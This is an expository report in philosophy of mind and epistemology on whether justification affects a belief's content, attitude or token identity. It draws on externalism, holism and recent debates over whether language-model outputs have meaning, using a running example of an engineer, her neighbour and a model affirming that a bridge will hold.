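# Does a belief's identity depend on its justification? Human believers and AI systems

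## What it means for two beliefs to be the same

In philosophy and cognitive science, to believe something is to take it to be true. This doesn't require deep conviction or reflection. People believe that they have heads, and that there is a mug on the desk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers today treat belief as a propositional attitude, a relation between a believer and a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and a that-clause usually names it. A belief's individuation is what distinguishes it from other beliefs. Justification is a separate topic, concerning what supports a belief and whether that support is good enough. The two topics overlap when people accept the same sentence for entirely different reasons, because it is then unclear whether they hold the same belief.

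An engineer accepts that the old bridge will hold a ten-tonne lorry because she has calculated the loads. Her neighbour accepts it because his uncle said so. A language model affirms it because of the text its developers trained it on. All three give the same answer, and all three answers are wrong if the bridge collapses under the lorry. It is harder to say whether they share a belief, and one may doubt that the model has a belief at all.

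A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. When text comes in, the program cuts it into word fragments, turns each fragment into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The values computed along the way are the network's internal activity, which varies with the input. The last layer yields a probability for every fragment that might come next; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next in a huge body of text. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on sample conversations or people's ratings of its answers, so that it acts as an assistant.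 In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and new information can enter only through the context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once. So a model might affirm the sentence about the bridge because training left a trace in its weights, or because a user has pasted an inspection report into the conversation. The example concerns the first case.

Older writing on belief assumed that artificial systems such as thermostats and chess computers had beliefs only on very permissive theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says language models put pressure on this assumption, because they may qualify on a wider range of theories if their internal representations are complex enough. Whether a system has beliefs therefore depends on the theory of belief. Traiger (2009), answering a reader's question about the word "individuation", compares beliefs with cars in a parking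 lot. People can easily say whether the lot holds two cars or five because they know well enough what a car is. They are less clear about what a belief is, and there may be one belief on one theory and two on another.

### Content, attitude and token

Part of the difficulty is that the word "belief" has more than one meaning. Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, gives the example of his belief that it is sunny. "Belief" can mean what he believes, which is true, or his believing it, which is rational and helped cause his decision to leave his coat at home. David (2002), in *Content Essentialism*, divides the second meaning into types and tokens. Believing that flies are insects is a type of state, which millions of people can be in. A token belief is one person's particular state of that type, with its own date. David notes that some philosophers see no sense in talk of token beliefs,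 a position he finds respectable but sets aside.

The question about the engineer and her neighbour is several questions. One is about the content of their beliefs, which is what they believe and what can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide contents, even before they consider the grounds for a belief. On a coarse-grained view, two beliefs have the same content if they would be true in exactly the same possible circumstances. It seems to follow that the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 and the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1 have the same content, because both are true in every possible circumstance. Most philosophers find that absurd and want a finer division. That leaves open how fine the division should be and whether it should ever reflect differences in evidence.

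Another question is attitude, or how someone holds a content. The engineer could suppose that the bridge will hold, to see what follows, or hope that it will. A haulier might plan a route assuming that it will hold without being convinced, and many philosophers distinguish this kind of acceptance from belief. The example assumes that the engineer and her neighbour both actually believe it. The model's attitude is as open a question as the content, since the model can also produce the sentence when a user asks for a line of dialogue in a story.

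The engineer and her neighbour trivially have two different token beliefs, since each has their own state, and this would be true even if both had done the same calculation. The more interesting question is whether the engineer would have had the same token belief if she had relied on her own uncle instead. Everyday talk gives little help here. David argues that when people say they "have the same belief", they nearly always mean the proposition, and that they hardly ever refer to token states at all.

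Claims about token beliefs depend on what a token is, and David contrasts two conceptions. Jaegwon Kim treats a token state as something like a bundle of a person, a property and a time, such as the engineer, the property of believing that the bridge will hold, and this week. The bundle doesn't include grounds, so changing them would leave the token the same unless they were written into the property. Donald Davidson treats a token as a concrete particular with no such structure, and David grants that its identity conditions are about as obscure as those of any other concrete thing. A believer may also have more than one token of the same belief. Some cognitive scientists hold that a mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, with copies of the same belief in different fragments. If they are right, an engineer who had both calculated the loads and heard her uncle's opinion might have two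 token beliefs that the bridge will hold.

### What a belief consists in

Theories of belief differ over what must be true of someone who believes that a bridge will hold. On representational accounts, the person has an internal representation with that content, which is available for reasoning and planning in the way characteristic of belief. On dispositional accounts, believing is being disposed to act as though the bridge will hold and, in more liberal versions, to think and feel accordingly. Functionalists define belief by its typical causes and effects. Perception and inference lead to it, and it combines with desires to produce action. Interpretationists hold that someone has the belief if an outside observer can make good sense of the person's behaviour by attributing it to them, along with other beliefs and desires. These accounts can overlap. Jerry Fodor combined functionalism with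 representationalism, and Daniel Dennett combined it with interpretationism.

Theories of belief differ in how far they allow a belief's grounds to count toward its identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the causal relations that functionalists use into backward-looking ones, which lead to a belief, and forward-looking ones, which flow from it. It suggests that a dispositionalist can be seen as a functionalist who counts only the forward-looking relations. A belief's relations to evidence and inference are backward-looking. It does not follow that functionalists must distinguish the engineer's belief from her neighbour's, because they usually speak of what typically causes a belief of a given kind. This leaves open whether the actual cause of one person's belief matters to its identity.

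This caution rests on a general distinction between constituting a belief (being part of what makes it that belief), causing it, and being evidence that someone has it. The uncle's remark caused the neighbour's belief, and the fact that the neighbour drove a loaded lorry onto the bridge is evidence that he has it, but neither fact settles what the belief consists in. Philosophers can agree, for example, that a readiness to say "yes, it will hold" is a good sign of belief, but disagree about whether belief consists in that readiness.

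A cause can still be constitutive, meaning part of what makes something the kind of thing it is. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a burn from a lamp is not a sunburn even if the skin looks identical. Content externalism, the view that content depends partly on the believer's physical or social surroundings, makes this kind of claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines it as a claim about what contents depend on "in a constitutive manner", which is stronger than the obvious point that surroundings influence what people think. Anyone who holds that grounds matter to a belief's identity needs a similar argument that the dependence is constitutive, beyond the fact that different grounds produced the two beliefs.

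### Having grounds, relying on them and stating them

"Justified" is ambiguous too. Suppose the neighbour has seen and understood the engineer's figures but ignores them and goes on trusting his uncle. The figures give him good grounds for his belief, but he does not base his belief on them. Epistemologists describe this difference using two terms that go back to Roderick Firth in 1978. As Silva and Oliveira explain in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, a person has propositional justification when he has sufficient reason to believe something, whether or not he believes it. Doxastic justification belongs to an actual belief, and on the usual view it requires that the belief be suitably connected to those reasons. The uncle may still be a good source. If he has driven gravel over the bridge for thirty years, the neighbour's belief could be well justified on a ground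 quite unlike the engineer's.

The connection between a belief and its grounds is called the basing relation, and philosophers disagree about its nature. It cannot be just any causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not one of his grounds for that belief.

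Neta, in *Basing Is Conjuring*, uses another case to distinguish a reason to believe something, a reason why someone believes it, and a reason for which they believe it. So-Hyun sees a Chinese Crested dog just as her friend Adede points at it and names the breed. Adede is trustworthy and So-Hyun has evidence of this, but So-Hyun does not trust her. Adede's remark is a reason to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested. It is also a reason why So-Hyun believes it, since it drew her attention to the dog and jogged her memory. But the reason for which she believes it is her recollection of what such dogs look like. The training text is plainly a reason why the language model affirms the sentence about the bridge. It is a substantial question whether the text could also be a reason for which the model affirms it. Neta is tempted to say that there are only reasons why a fly moves towards a light,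 not reasons for which it does so, and a sceptic would say the same of the model.

Two believers can even use the same considerations in different ways. Silva and Oliveira discuss a case from John Turri in which two jurors know the same strong evidence against a defendant and both infer his guilt from it. One of them thinks the evidence shows guilt only because she read in tea leaves that it does. She relies on good reasons, but her belief does not seem justified. So it is best to count as grounds both the considerations someone uses and the process by which they reach the belief.

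Being justified in a belief is different from being able to state one's grounds for it. William Alston, in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, distinguishes being justified, which is a condition one is in, from justifying a belief, which is something one does. Someone who sees milk on the table can be justified in believing it is there without having done anything to show it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, likewise leaves open whether a justified believer can give the justification. Other examples come from memory. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but cannot recall how they learned it.

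Leite (2004) dissents in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, arguing that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend one's belief adequately when asked under suitable conditions. If someone makes a surprising claim, offers reasons that fail to support it and has no reply when others point this out, it would be dogmatic to keep insisting on the claim. Leite also thinks that a speaker who gives a reason often commits herself to it and makes it hers, rather than just reporting a ground she already had. Alston's milk example is strong for perception, but it applies less easily to the bridge, because nobody can simply see its load limit.

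Justification internalists hold that everything that justifies a belief must lie within the believer's own perspective, while justification externalists hold that outside facts, such as the reliability of a method, can also count. This dispute is separate from the one over content externalism, and a person may be an externalist about one and an internalist about the other.

### Three ways justification could enter

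Justification might affect a belief's identity through the belief's content, the attitude or the token. This report's labels for the three resulting claims are not standard terms in the literature.

*Content dependence* is the claim that relations of justification partly fix what someone believes. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows its appeal. Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too. Imagine their views drifting apart until Ani takes a fish to be any earthly animal in regular contact with Martians. By then what would count for her as a reason to call something a fish has nothing to do with what would count for him, and it seems wrong to say that they believe the same thing about salmon. (The example comes from the debate over holism, the broader view that a belief's content depends on its place in a large body of beliefs.)

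*Attitude dependence* is the claim that a state is a belief only if it responds to evidence or reasons. Some philosophers hold that believing requires the capacity to revise one's beliefs rationally. Others reply that some delusions are beliefs even though they resist all evidence.

*Basis dependence* is the claim that a token belief would have been a different one if the believer had held it on different grounds.

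Someone could consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Suppose the neighbour would go on affirming that the bridge will hold whatever he saw, even open cracks. One might grant that he and the engineer have the same proposition in mind, since both are talking about the same bridge and the same load, but deny that his state is a belief; perhaps it is closer to family loyalty. This view accepts attitude dependence but not content dependence. The reverse view fits the Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a relative. The patient may be able to think about impostors only because he knows, in general, what would be evidence of one. His conviction about this relative could still be a belief even though no evidence changes it.

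Neither attitude dependence nor basis dependence entails the other. Suppose the engineer first heard about the bridge from her father and worked out the loads years later. Good evidence would have changed her mind at every stage, so her state meets the demand that attitude dependence places on a belief. Yet it is natural to describe her as having one lasting belief that gained new support, and that description is incompatible with basis dependence. Conversely, a philosopher might think that a token belief owes its identity to its origin, much as some think that a person could not have had different parents. On that view, a belief formed by wishful thinking could not have been formed by calculation, but it remains open whether beliefs must respond to evidence.

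Content dependence and basis dependence are the easiest to confuse. Suppose the engineer sets aside her calculation and relies on a load test instead. She would still count the same things for or against the strength of the bridge, so content dependence gives no reason to think that she now believes something else. Her actual ground has changed, but that matters only if basis dependence is true. Similarly, if her neighbour would defer to her figures and treats the same findings as bearing on the bridge, content dependence by itself does not separate his belief from hers, however differently they reached them. A philosopher who thinks that reference alone fixes content, so that evidence plays no part in it, can still accept basis dependence and say that the engineer's particular state could not have rested on an uncle's word.

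## Content fixed by reference and environment

If reference and environment alone fix content, the engineer and her neighbour have the same belief as long as they have the same bridge in mind and think the same thing about it. Her calculation and what his uncle told him explain how each came to the belief, but neither is part of what they believe. Philosophers developed several theories with this implication to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of brain activity, can be about anything, by appealing to causal or historical relations between the state and the world.

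### Tracking theories and the single belief

Fred Dretske started from the way smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer reading carries information about temperature. On his definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state carries the information that p if and only if its occurrence, under suitable background conditions, gives p a probability of 1. Carrying information can't be all there is to belief, because beliefs can be false, and no state carries the information that p when p is false.

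Dretske's solution relies on learning. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. The bird already has an inner state that occurs when a monarch is in view, and learning connects that state to avoidance because the state indicates monarchs. Indicating monarchs then becomes the state's function, much as pumping blood is the heart's. If a harmless butterfly with similar markings later triggers the state, the bird misrepresents it as a monarch. So a state's content depends on the information it carried by the end of the learning period, and the state need not carry that information every time it occurs afterwards.

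Jerry Fodor wanted an account that didn't rely on a learning period. Zebras cause people to use the concept ZEBRA, but a cleverly painted mule can too. If a concept referred to whatever causes its use, ZEBRA would refer to both, and applying it to a painted mule would not be a mistake. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence says that ZEBRA refers only to zebras because the mules' link to the concept depends on the zebras' link, and not the other way round. If zebras no longer caused people to use the concept, mules painted to look like them wouldn't either. But if people learned to recognize painted mules, zebras would still cause them to use it.

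Neither theory mentions what a believer would count as evidence. One person may recognise zebras by their stripes and another by the sign on the enclosure. Fodor grants that people usually need some knowledge and inference to keep their thoughts causally linked to zebras, but he holds that these only sustain the link, and that the link alone fixes the content. He also accepts the surprising consequence that, if each concept has its own link to the world, no belief requires any other, and a mind could in principle have just one. Philosophers call this position atomism. It is easier to accept for a belief like the belief that there is a zebra here than for the belief about the bridge, because no sense organ responds to a capacity to carry ten tonnes. People's thoughts connect with that property only through calculations, load tests and what other people tell them, and a mind with a single belief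 would have none of these. Fodor can reply that some other mechanism might sustain the link, but it is difficult to say what it would be.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis case

Hilary Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth argument begins with a speaker on Earth before anyone knew the chemistry of water. The liquid he calls "water" is H2O. Putnam then imagines a distant planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. An internally identical duplicate of the speaker lives there and also calls the local liquid "water". (The story ignores that human bodies contain water.) Putnam judges that if the speaker from Earth called a glass of XYZ "water", he would be wrong, whereas his twin, speaking his own language, would be right. So their words refer to different liquids, and since the two are alike inside, nothing inside them accounts for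 the difference.

That conclusion is about words, but it extends to beliefs if each speaker believes what his sentence expresses. In that case, the speaker on Earth believes that water is drinkable, and the speaker on Twin Earth believes that "twater", as philosophers call the liquid there, is drinkable.

The case shows only that grounds within a believer's perspective are not enough to fix content. As far as either twin can tell, they have the same grounds, yet they believe different things. (If grounds include outside facts, such as having actually seen water, the twins' grounds differ too.) The engineer and her neighbour have different grounds but apparently the same content, so Putnam's remarks about trees fit them better. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each only as a deciduous tree found in North America. His word "elm" still referred to elms because other people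 in his community knew the difference. A botanist who has examined the leaves and a man who has only heard the news can therefore both believe that the elms are diseased.

Tyler Burge's 1979 arthritis case moves the argument from chemistry to social convention. A man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and inner life, in a community that uses the word "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that the man in this community has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody around him has ever singled out that disease. He believes instead that he has "tarthritis",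 David's name for the wider ailment, and he may well be right.

If the verdict is correct, what someone believes can depend on how other people use a word that he partly misunderstands. One could object that the man had a private notion and was mistaken only about the word. Burge replies that no one treats him this way. Others take his remark about his thigh at face value, and once the doctor corrects him, he doesn't protest that he meant something else. This reply is persuasive, but it gives justification a small role. The man's readiness to let a doctor settle the matter seems to be part of why he counts as thinking about arthritis. If he had dismissed everything doctors said about the word, it would be less clear that he was thinking about arthritis. His particular reasons for the belief about his thigh don't matter in this way. Similarly, to have beliefs about load limits, the neighbour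 may need to accept that engineers know best what a load limit is, even if he trusts his uncle about this bridge.

### Whether a belief could have had another content

People sometimes sum up these arguments by saying that beliefs are not in the head. David shows that this conclusion needs a further premise, which he calls content essentialism, that the same belief could not have had a different content. The premise could fail if believing that snow is white consists in having an inner sentence stored in the right way. Sentences don't have their meanings essentially, since the words "snow is white" could have meant that flies are mammals. If inner sentences are like this, a person could be in the same state while the state had a different content. His head would determine which state he is in, even though his surroundings would help determine what the inner sentence means.

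Burge accepts content essentialism and uses it to argue that token beliefs are not brain states, since the man's brain is the same in both communities while his belief differs. He supports content essentialism by pointing to how people ordinarily tell beliefs apart. David replies that sorting things by a feature doesn't show that they couldn't exist without it. Any husband of Mary's is married to Mary, but he could have stayed single. David also thinks that anyone who takes token beliefs to be physical states should reject content essentialism, since he sees no reason why something essentially physical should have its content essentially. He doubts that immaterial states would have their content essentially either.

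This limits what we can infer about token beliefs from a change of content. Suppose content dependence is true and the engineer's standards of evidence changed so much that she came to believe something else about the bridge. She might then have a new token belief, or the old one with a new content. On Kim's conception of tokens, it would have to be new, because the property of believing that thing is one of the token's components. On Davidson's conception, this follows only if we also assume content essentialism.

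### Where justification returns

Reference alone seems too coarse to fix content, because someone can think of one thing in two ways without realising it. Ancient stargazers called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. If reference alone fixes content, the belief that Hesperus is Phosphorus has the same content as the belief that Hesperus is Hesperus. But anyone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without observing the sky, while astronomers had to observe it to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

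Followers of Gottlob Frege hold that a belief's content includes a way of thinking of the object. On the rival theory of direct designation, a name contributes only the thing it names. The two sides often disagree about whether swapping two names for the same thing in a report of someone's belief can make a true report false. Geirsson (2002), in *Justification and Ways of Believing*, objects that both sides have tended to treat all such reports alike. He argues that swapping names in reports that involve justification, including reports of knowledge, needs separate treatment from swapping them in reports of belief alone. A defender of direct designation could then say that someone who believes that Hesperus is bright thereby believes that Phosphorus is bright, but deny that the justification carries over from one name to the other.

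Suppose the neighbour has also read in a county list that structure 114 will hold ten tonnes, without realising that structure 114 is the old bridge. An inspector's report on structure 114 would support what he read in the list, but he would not connect it with what his uncle told him. A Fregean would say that he believes two contents. Someone who holds that reference fixes content would say that he believes a single content in two ways, and that justification attaches to those ways of believing it. Both can agree that evidence divides his beliefs more finely than reference does, but they disagree about whether that finer division belongs to content.

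In *Fixing Reference* (2015), Imogen Dickie gives justification a larger role by using it to explain reference itself. She asks what makes a belief about one particular object rather than another. Ninan's *Aboutness and Justification* (2017) gives her rough answer as follows: the belief is about the object that plays a certain role in its justification. In Ninan's example, Betty points at a cup and believes that it is empty. On Dickie's account, Betty has a body of beliefs that she treats as being about one thing, and she favours looking as the way to justify them. When looking conflicts with other evidence, she goes by what she sees. The beliefs are about a given object if and only if their justification converges on it, which means that if Betty is justified in believing that the cup is empty, she would be unlucky if that object were not empty. The cup in front of her meets this condition,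 but a matching cup in the next room does not, because that one could be full without her being unlucky.

Dickie's proposal is a form of content dependence, but it doesn't imply that the engineer's belief differs in content from her neighbour's. Calculation and a reliable uncle's testimony can converge on the same bridge, and then both beliefs are about it. So justification could help fix what a belief is about even if two people with very different justifications have beliefs about the same thing. Dickie's claim that each body of beliefs has a favoured route of justification that overrides the others is less convincing, since the engineer might trust her eyes about a crack in the bridge and her figures about its strength.

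Ninan worries that the account is circular. Dickie explains justification in terms of what tends to lead to true beliefs. But whether Betty's belief that the cup is empty is true depends on which cup it is about. If we must already know which cup it is about to say that looking justifies her belief, justification cannot explain why the belief is about that cup. The objection threatens the stronger claim that justification explains reference, but Dickie's principle could still be correct about how the two go together.

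Justification also has a role in some externalist accounts of reference. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) discusses an example from Timothy Williamson. Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about her character, all of them false. By coincidence, they are all true of Ceres, a woman in New Zealand. If interpreters had to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, they would take him to be thinking of Ceres, but he is obviously thinking of Bea. Williamson explains this by tying reference to knowledge. Alex can know things about Bea, such as that she is in front of him, because he sees her, and he has no comparable connection with Ceres. On this view, a causal relation to a thing makes reference to that thing possible only if the relation is also a way of gaining knowledge about it.

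### Whether a language model can refer to the bridge

Cappelen and Dever use externalism to explain how the outputs of AI systems could have content. A banknote's value depends on what people do with it, so examining its fibres and molecules would never reveal what makes it valuable. Similarly, they argue, researchers should look for the content of a neural network's output in its history and surroundings. Because philosophers devised externalist theories for human beings, some features must be dropped. For instance, a theory that requires a speaker to perceive an object should require only some suitable source of information about it. To choose between versions, they adapt Williamson's idea and prefer the version that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge.

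Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that rates a woman called Lucie as a high credit risk. They borrow a principle from Gareth Evans to explain reference to individuals: a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Lucie can be that source even if much of the information is false. The principle gives a simple result for a well-documented bridge. Inspectors and local reporters wrote about the bridge, and developers trained the model on their writing, so the model's sentence is about the same bridge as the engineer's belief. The result is less clear if the model's training included only the phrase "the old bridge", which people use of thousands of bridges. The meaning of the rest of the sentence is also harder to establish. SmartCredit's developers score its outputs against the verdicts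 of human credit assessors, so credit risk is an obvious candidate for what those outputs are about. A language model's basic training scores its predictions of text, and nobody checks them against the strength of bridges. Cappelen and Dever offer their account as a first sketch of an alternative to scepticism about content in AI, and do not claim to have refuted the sceptic.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meanings on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. To support the first premise, they describe Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean the equipment. What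 she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. The required intentions need not be conscious or easy to state. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that her concept of the animal explains why she spoke.

Several of their reasons for denying that models have anything similar concern how the program processes text. It splits words into fragments for efficiency, without regard to meaning, and the same kind of network could process proteins instead of sentences. They add that the program assigns "bat" a single list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates a word's list based on the words before it, so "bat" can have different lists in a text about caves and a text about cricket. That weakens the technical argument,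 although a difference between two lists of numbers does not by itself amount to an intention to speak of one kind of bat.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) offer another externalist reply. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she still says something false about Peano. She picked up the name from people who use it for him, and a language model also picked up its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's condition that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Lucy meets this condition without thinking about it, but she would not meet it if she decided to call her pet aardvark "Peano". They argue that a model has no such intention. They also object to Cappelen and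 Dever that most effects do not represent their causes.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's sentence about the bridge is neither true nor false, even if the bridge collapses. A user who relied on it would have acted on a meaning that the user supplied, as someone might act on marks left by an ant in the sand that happened to look like a sentence. They add that people can still gain knowledge by treating such outputs as meaningful.

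One of their examples suggests a different reading. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but entirely different meanings, and they hold that a model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But the example closely resembles Twin Earth, and an externalist can accept it without accepting the conclusion. Putnam's twins are also alike on the inside, and nobody infers that their words mean nothing. The disagreement is over whether a history of use is enough to give a model's words meaning or whether the model also needs something like an intention, and the example doesn't settle that.

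Another objection is that a model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything it writes about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causal chains can be long. Cats lead people to write about cats, and that writing affects the network. They add that a state can represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. Text about the bridge could fit either pattern. An inspection report is an effect of the bridge, while design documents written before it was built share a cause with it, the engineer's plan. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it receives, as scientists do about things too small to see. The objection also doesn't apply to models that take in images.

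Given these answers, a lack of senses does not in general prevent reference. The neighbour also relies on other people's words for his belief about the bridge's strength. The answers do not establish that a given model represents this bridge, and Goldstein and Levinstein look for further evidence inside the network. On Dretske's theory, that evidence is needed because a state of the network might come to indicate, during training, either how strong the bridge is or only what people tend to write about it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text, so training may favour states of the first kind. But if the state came to indicate only what people write, its content would be closer to "people say the bridge will hold", which differs from the engineer's belief.

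## Content fixed by a belief's place among other beliefs

Holists about content think that what a person believes depends on what else the person believes. They therefore think a mind with only one belief is impossible, whereas Fodor's atomism allows for one. On their view, the engineer's belief that the bridge will hold gets its content from its links to her other beliefs about lorries, weight, steel and collapse. Her neighbour's beliefs on these subjects are quite different, so a holist can say that the two of them believe different things, even though both are thinking of the same bridge.

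### From confirmation to meaning

One well-known argument for holism combines a premise about meaning with a premise about evidence. The first comes from the logical positivists, who held that a sentence's meaning is its method of confirmation, or roughly what would count as evidence for or against it. The second comes from W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", a view now called confirmation holism.

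Suppose the engineer's figures predict that the deck will sag by less than 10 millimetres under a test lorry, but the gauge reads 15. She might conclude that the bridge is weaker than she thought, or she might suspect the gauge, the stated weight of the lorry, the stiffness she assumed for the steel, or her arithmetic. The reading counts against these assumptions taken together but doesn't show which one she should give up.

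If a sentence's meaning is its method of confirmation, and that method always involves many other sentences, then its meaning involves them too. On this argument, as Block puts it in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, asking what a sentence means by itself makes no more sense than asking what the word "of" means apart from any context.

Quine's point about evidence is plausible, but it has consequences for meaning only if meaning is a matter of evidence, which critics such as Fodor deny. Fodor (2004) holds that the concepts a person has depend on what the person can think about, not on what the person knows or can tell apart. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, makes a related point about interpreting other people. An interpreter has to test a whole theory of what a speaker thinks and means against all the evidence, but this is true of theories on any subject. It doesn't show that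 the contents of thoughts depend on one another, just as testing a theory of comets this way doesn't show that comets depend on one another.

Some opponents of holism cannot reply in this way. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, traces Michael Dummett's opposition to holism back to a roughly verificationist doctrine, close to the positivists' premise. A critic who starts from that doctrine would presumably have to deny that the evidence relevant to a sentence's meaning extends so far.

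Holism could still be true if this argument fails. Block describes another, which starts with how people learn scientific theories. Nobody learns Newton's terms "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions in words they already understand, because there are no such definitions. Students learn the terms together, along with procedures for solving problems. This is good evidence that the terms of a physical theory depend on one another, but it is less clear that "bridge" and "lorry" work the same way.

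### Inferential role and where to stop

Many holists start from inference instead of confirmation. According to inferential-role semantics, the content of a belief, or the meaning of the sentence that expresses it, is its role in inference. In *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, Block (1993) makes this precise by assigning each sentence an ordered pair of sets, the inferences to the sentence and the inferences from it. For "the bridge will hold ten tonnes", the first set might include the inference from "its calculated capacity is twelve tonnes", and the second might include the inference to "a nine-tonne lorry can cross". A word's meaning is then the set of these pairs for all the sentences that contain the word. If a depressing thought weakens someone's immune system, that effect is not part of the thought's content, because it is not an inference.

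The theory leads to holism if every inference counts toward a word's meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains, "squirrel" is inferentially linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and chains like this soon connect every word with every other.

Molecularism is a compromise between atomism and holism. Molecularists hold that only a small set of inferences fixes a word's meaning, so people with very different theories can mean the same thing by it. A molecularist might say that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is part of the word's meaning, while the inference to "dislikes commitment" is just an opinion about bachelors. The meaning of "and" might consist in the inferences from "p and q" to each of its parts, and from the two parts together to "p and q".

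Molecularists need a way to decide which inferences belong in the set. An obvious suggestion is to include analytic inferences, which are correct purely because of what the words mean. Quine argued that there is no sound distinction between analytic claims and claims that also depend on how the world is. Some philosophers conclude that there is no principled way to include some inferences and leave out others, so if any count, all do. Block calls this a fallacy, because there is also no principled line between bald and non-bald men, and it doesn't follow that everyone is bald.

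Analyticity might not help molecularists much anyway. Block points out that "cats are grown-up kittens" has the same form as "dogs are grown-up puppies", so the pattern alone doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. A theorist who explains all meaning by inference can't assume that people already understand "kitten" and "puppy". Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more optimistic in recent decades about finding a workable version of the analytic-synthetic distinction. Molecularism remains a live option, although philosophers haven't agreed on which inferences fix the meaning of even one ordinary noun.

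Even if all of a person's inferences help determine what she means, a change in one of them need not change what she means. Similarly, the winner of an election depends on all the votes, but one changed vote rarely changes the winner. The extreme form of holism requires the further assumption that any difference in what determines meaning changes the meaning. Most of the familiar objections to holism depend on this assumption.

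### Mrs T and the salmon

Stephen Stich, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), describes a woman he calls Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She followed politics when she was young, and President William McKinley's assassination in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she gradually lost her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before her death, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, what dying was, or even whether she herself had died. Stich reports that almost everyone he asked thought she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

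Stich uses the case against theories that classify a belief by its potential causes and effects. For simplicity, he supposes that the illness erased some of Mrs T's stored beliefs and left everything else alone. The state behind her answer would then have the same potential causes and effects as before. If someone could restore her belief that people who are assassinated die, she would again infer that McKinley is dead. A theory that classifies beliefs only by these potential causes and effects therefore implies that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. If that is wrong, then what a person believes depends partly on which other beliefs she actually has.

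Mrs T's case is strong evidence that a mind can't have only one belief. It is weaker evidence for holism, because Mrs T forgot, among other things, that assassinated people are dead, and a molecularist would surely count the inference from "assassinated" to "dead" as part of the meaning of "assassinated". If she had forgotten only who succeeded McKinley, most people would presumably say that she still believed he was assassinated.

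Stich doesn't think Mrs T's belief ended at a definite moment. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, from the same book, he says that it gradually became less and less similar in content to his own. He also thinks that judgments about such cases vary with the context. He imagines the producers of a quiz show discussing a little girl, Alice, who can recite "E = mc²" but knows no physics. If they are wondering whether she could answer a question about Einstein's equation, it is natural to say that she knows that E = mc². If someone needs her to solve a problem with the equation, it is more natural to deny that she believes it.

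Stich concludes that when we say what someone believes, we are comparing their mental state to one we would express with the same words. The two states can be similar in their potential causes and effects, in the beliefs around them or in what they refer to, and the context determines which similarity matters most. A haulier who wants to know who would drive a lorry across the bridge can say that the engineer and her neighbour believe the same thing, but a council that needs someone to defend the load limit at an inquiry has reason to treat their beliefs as different.

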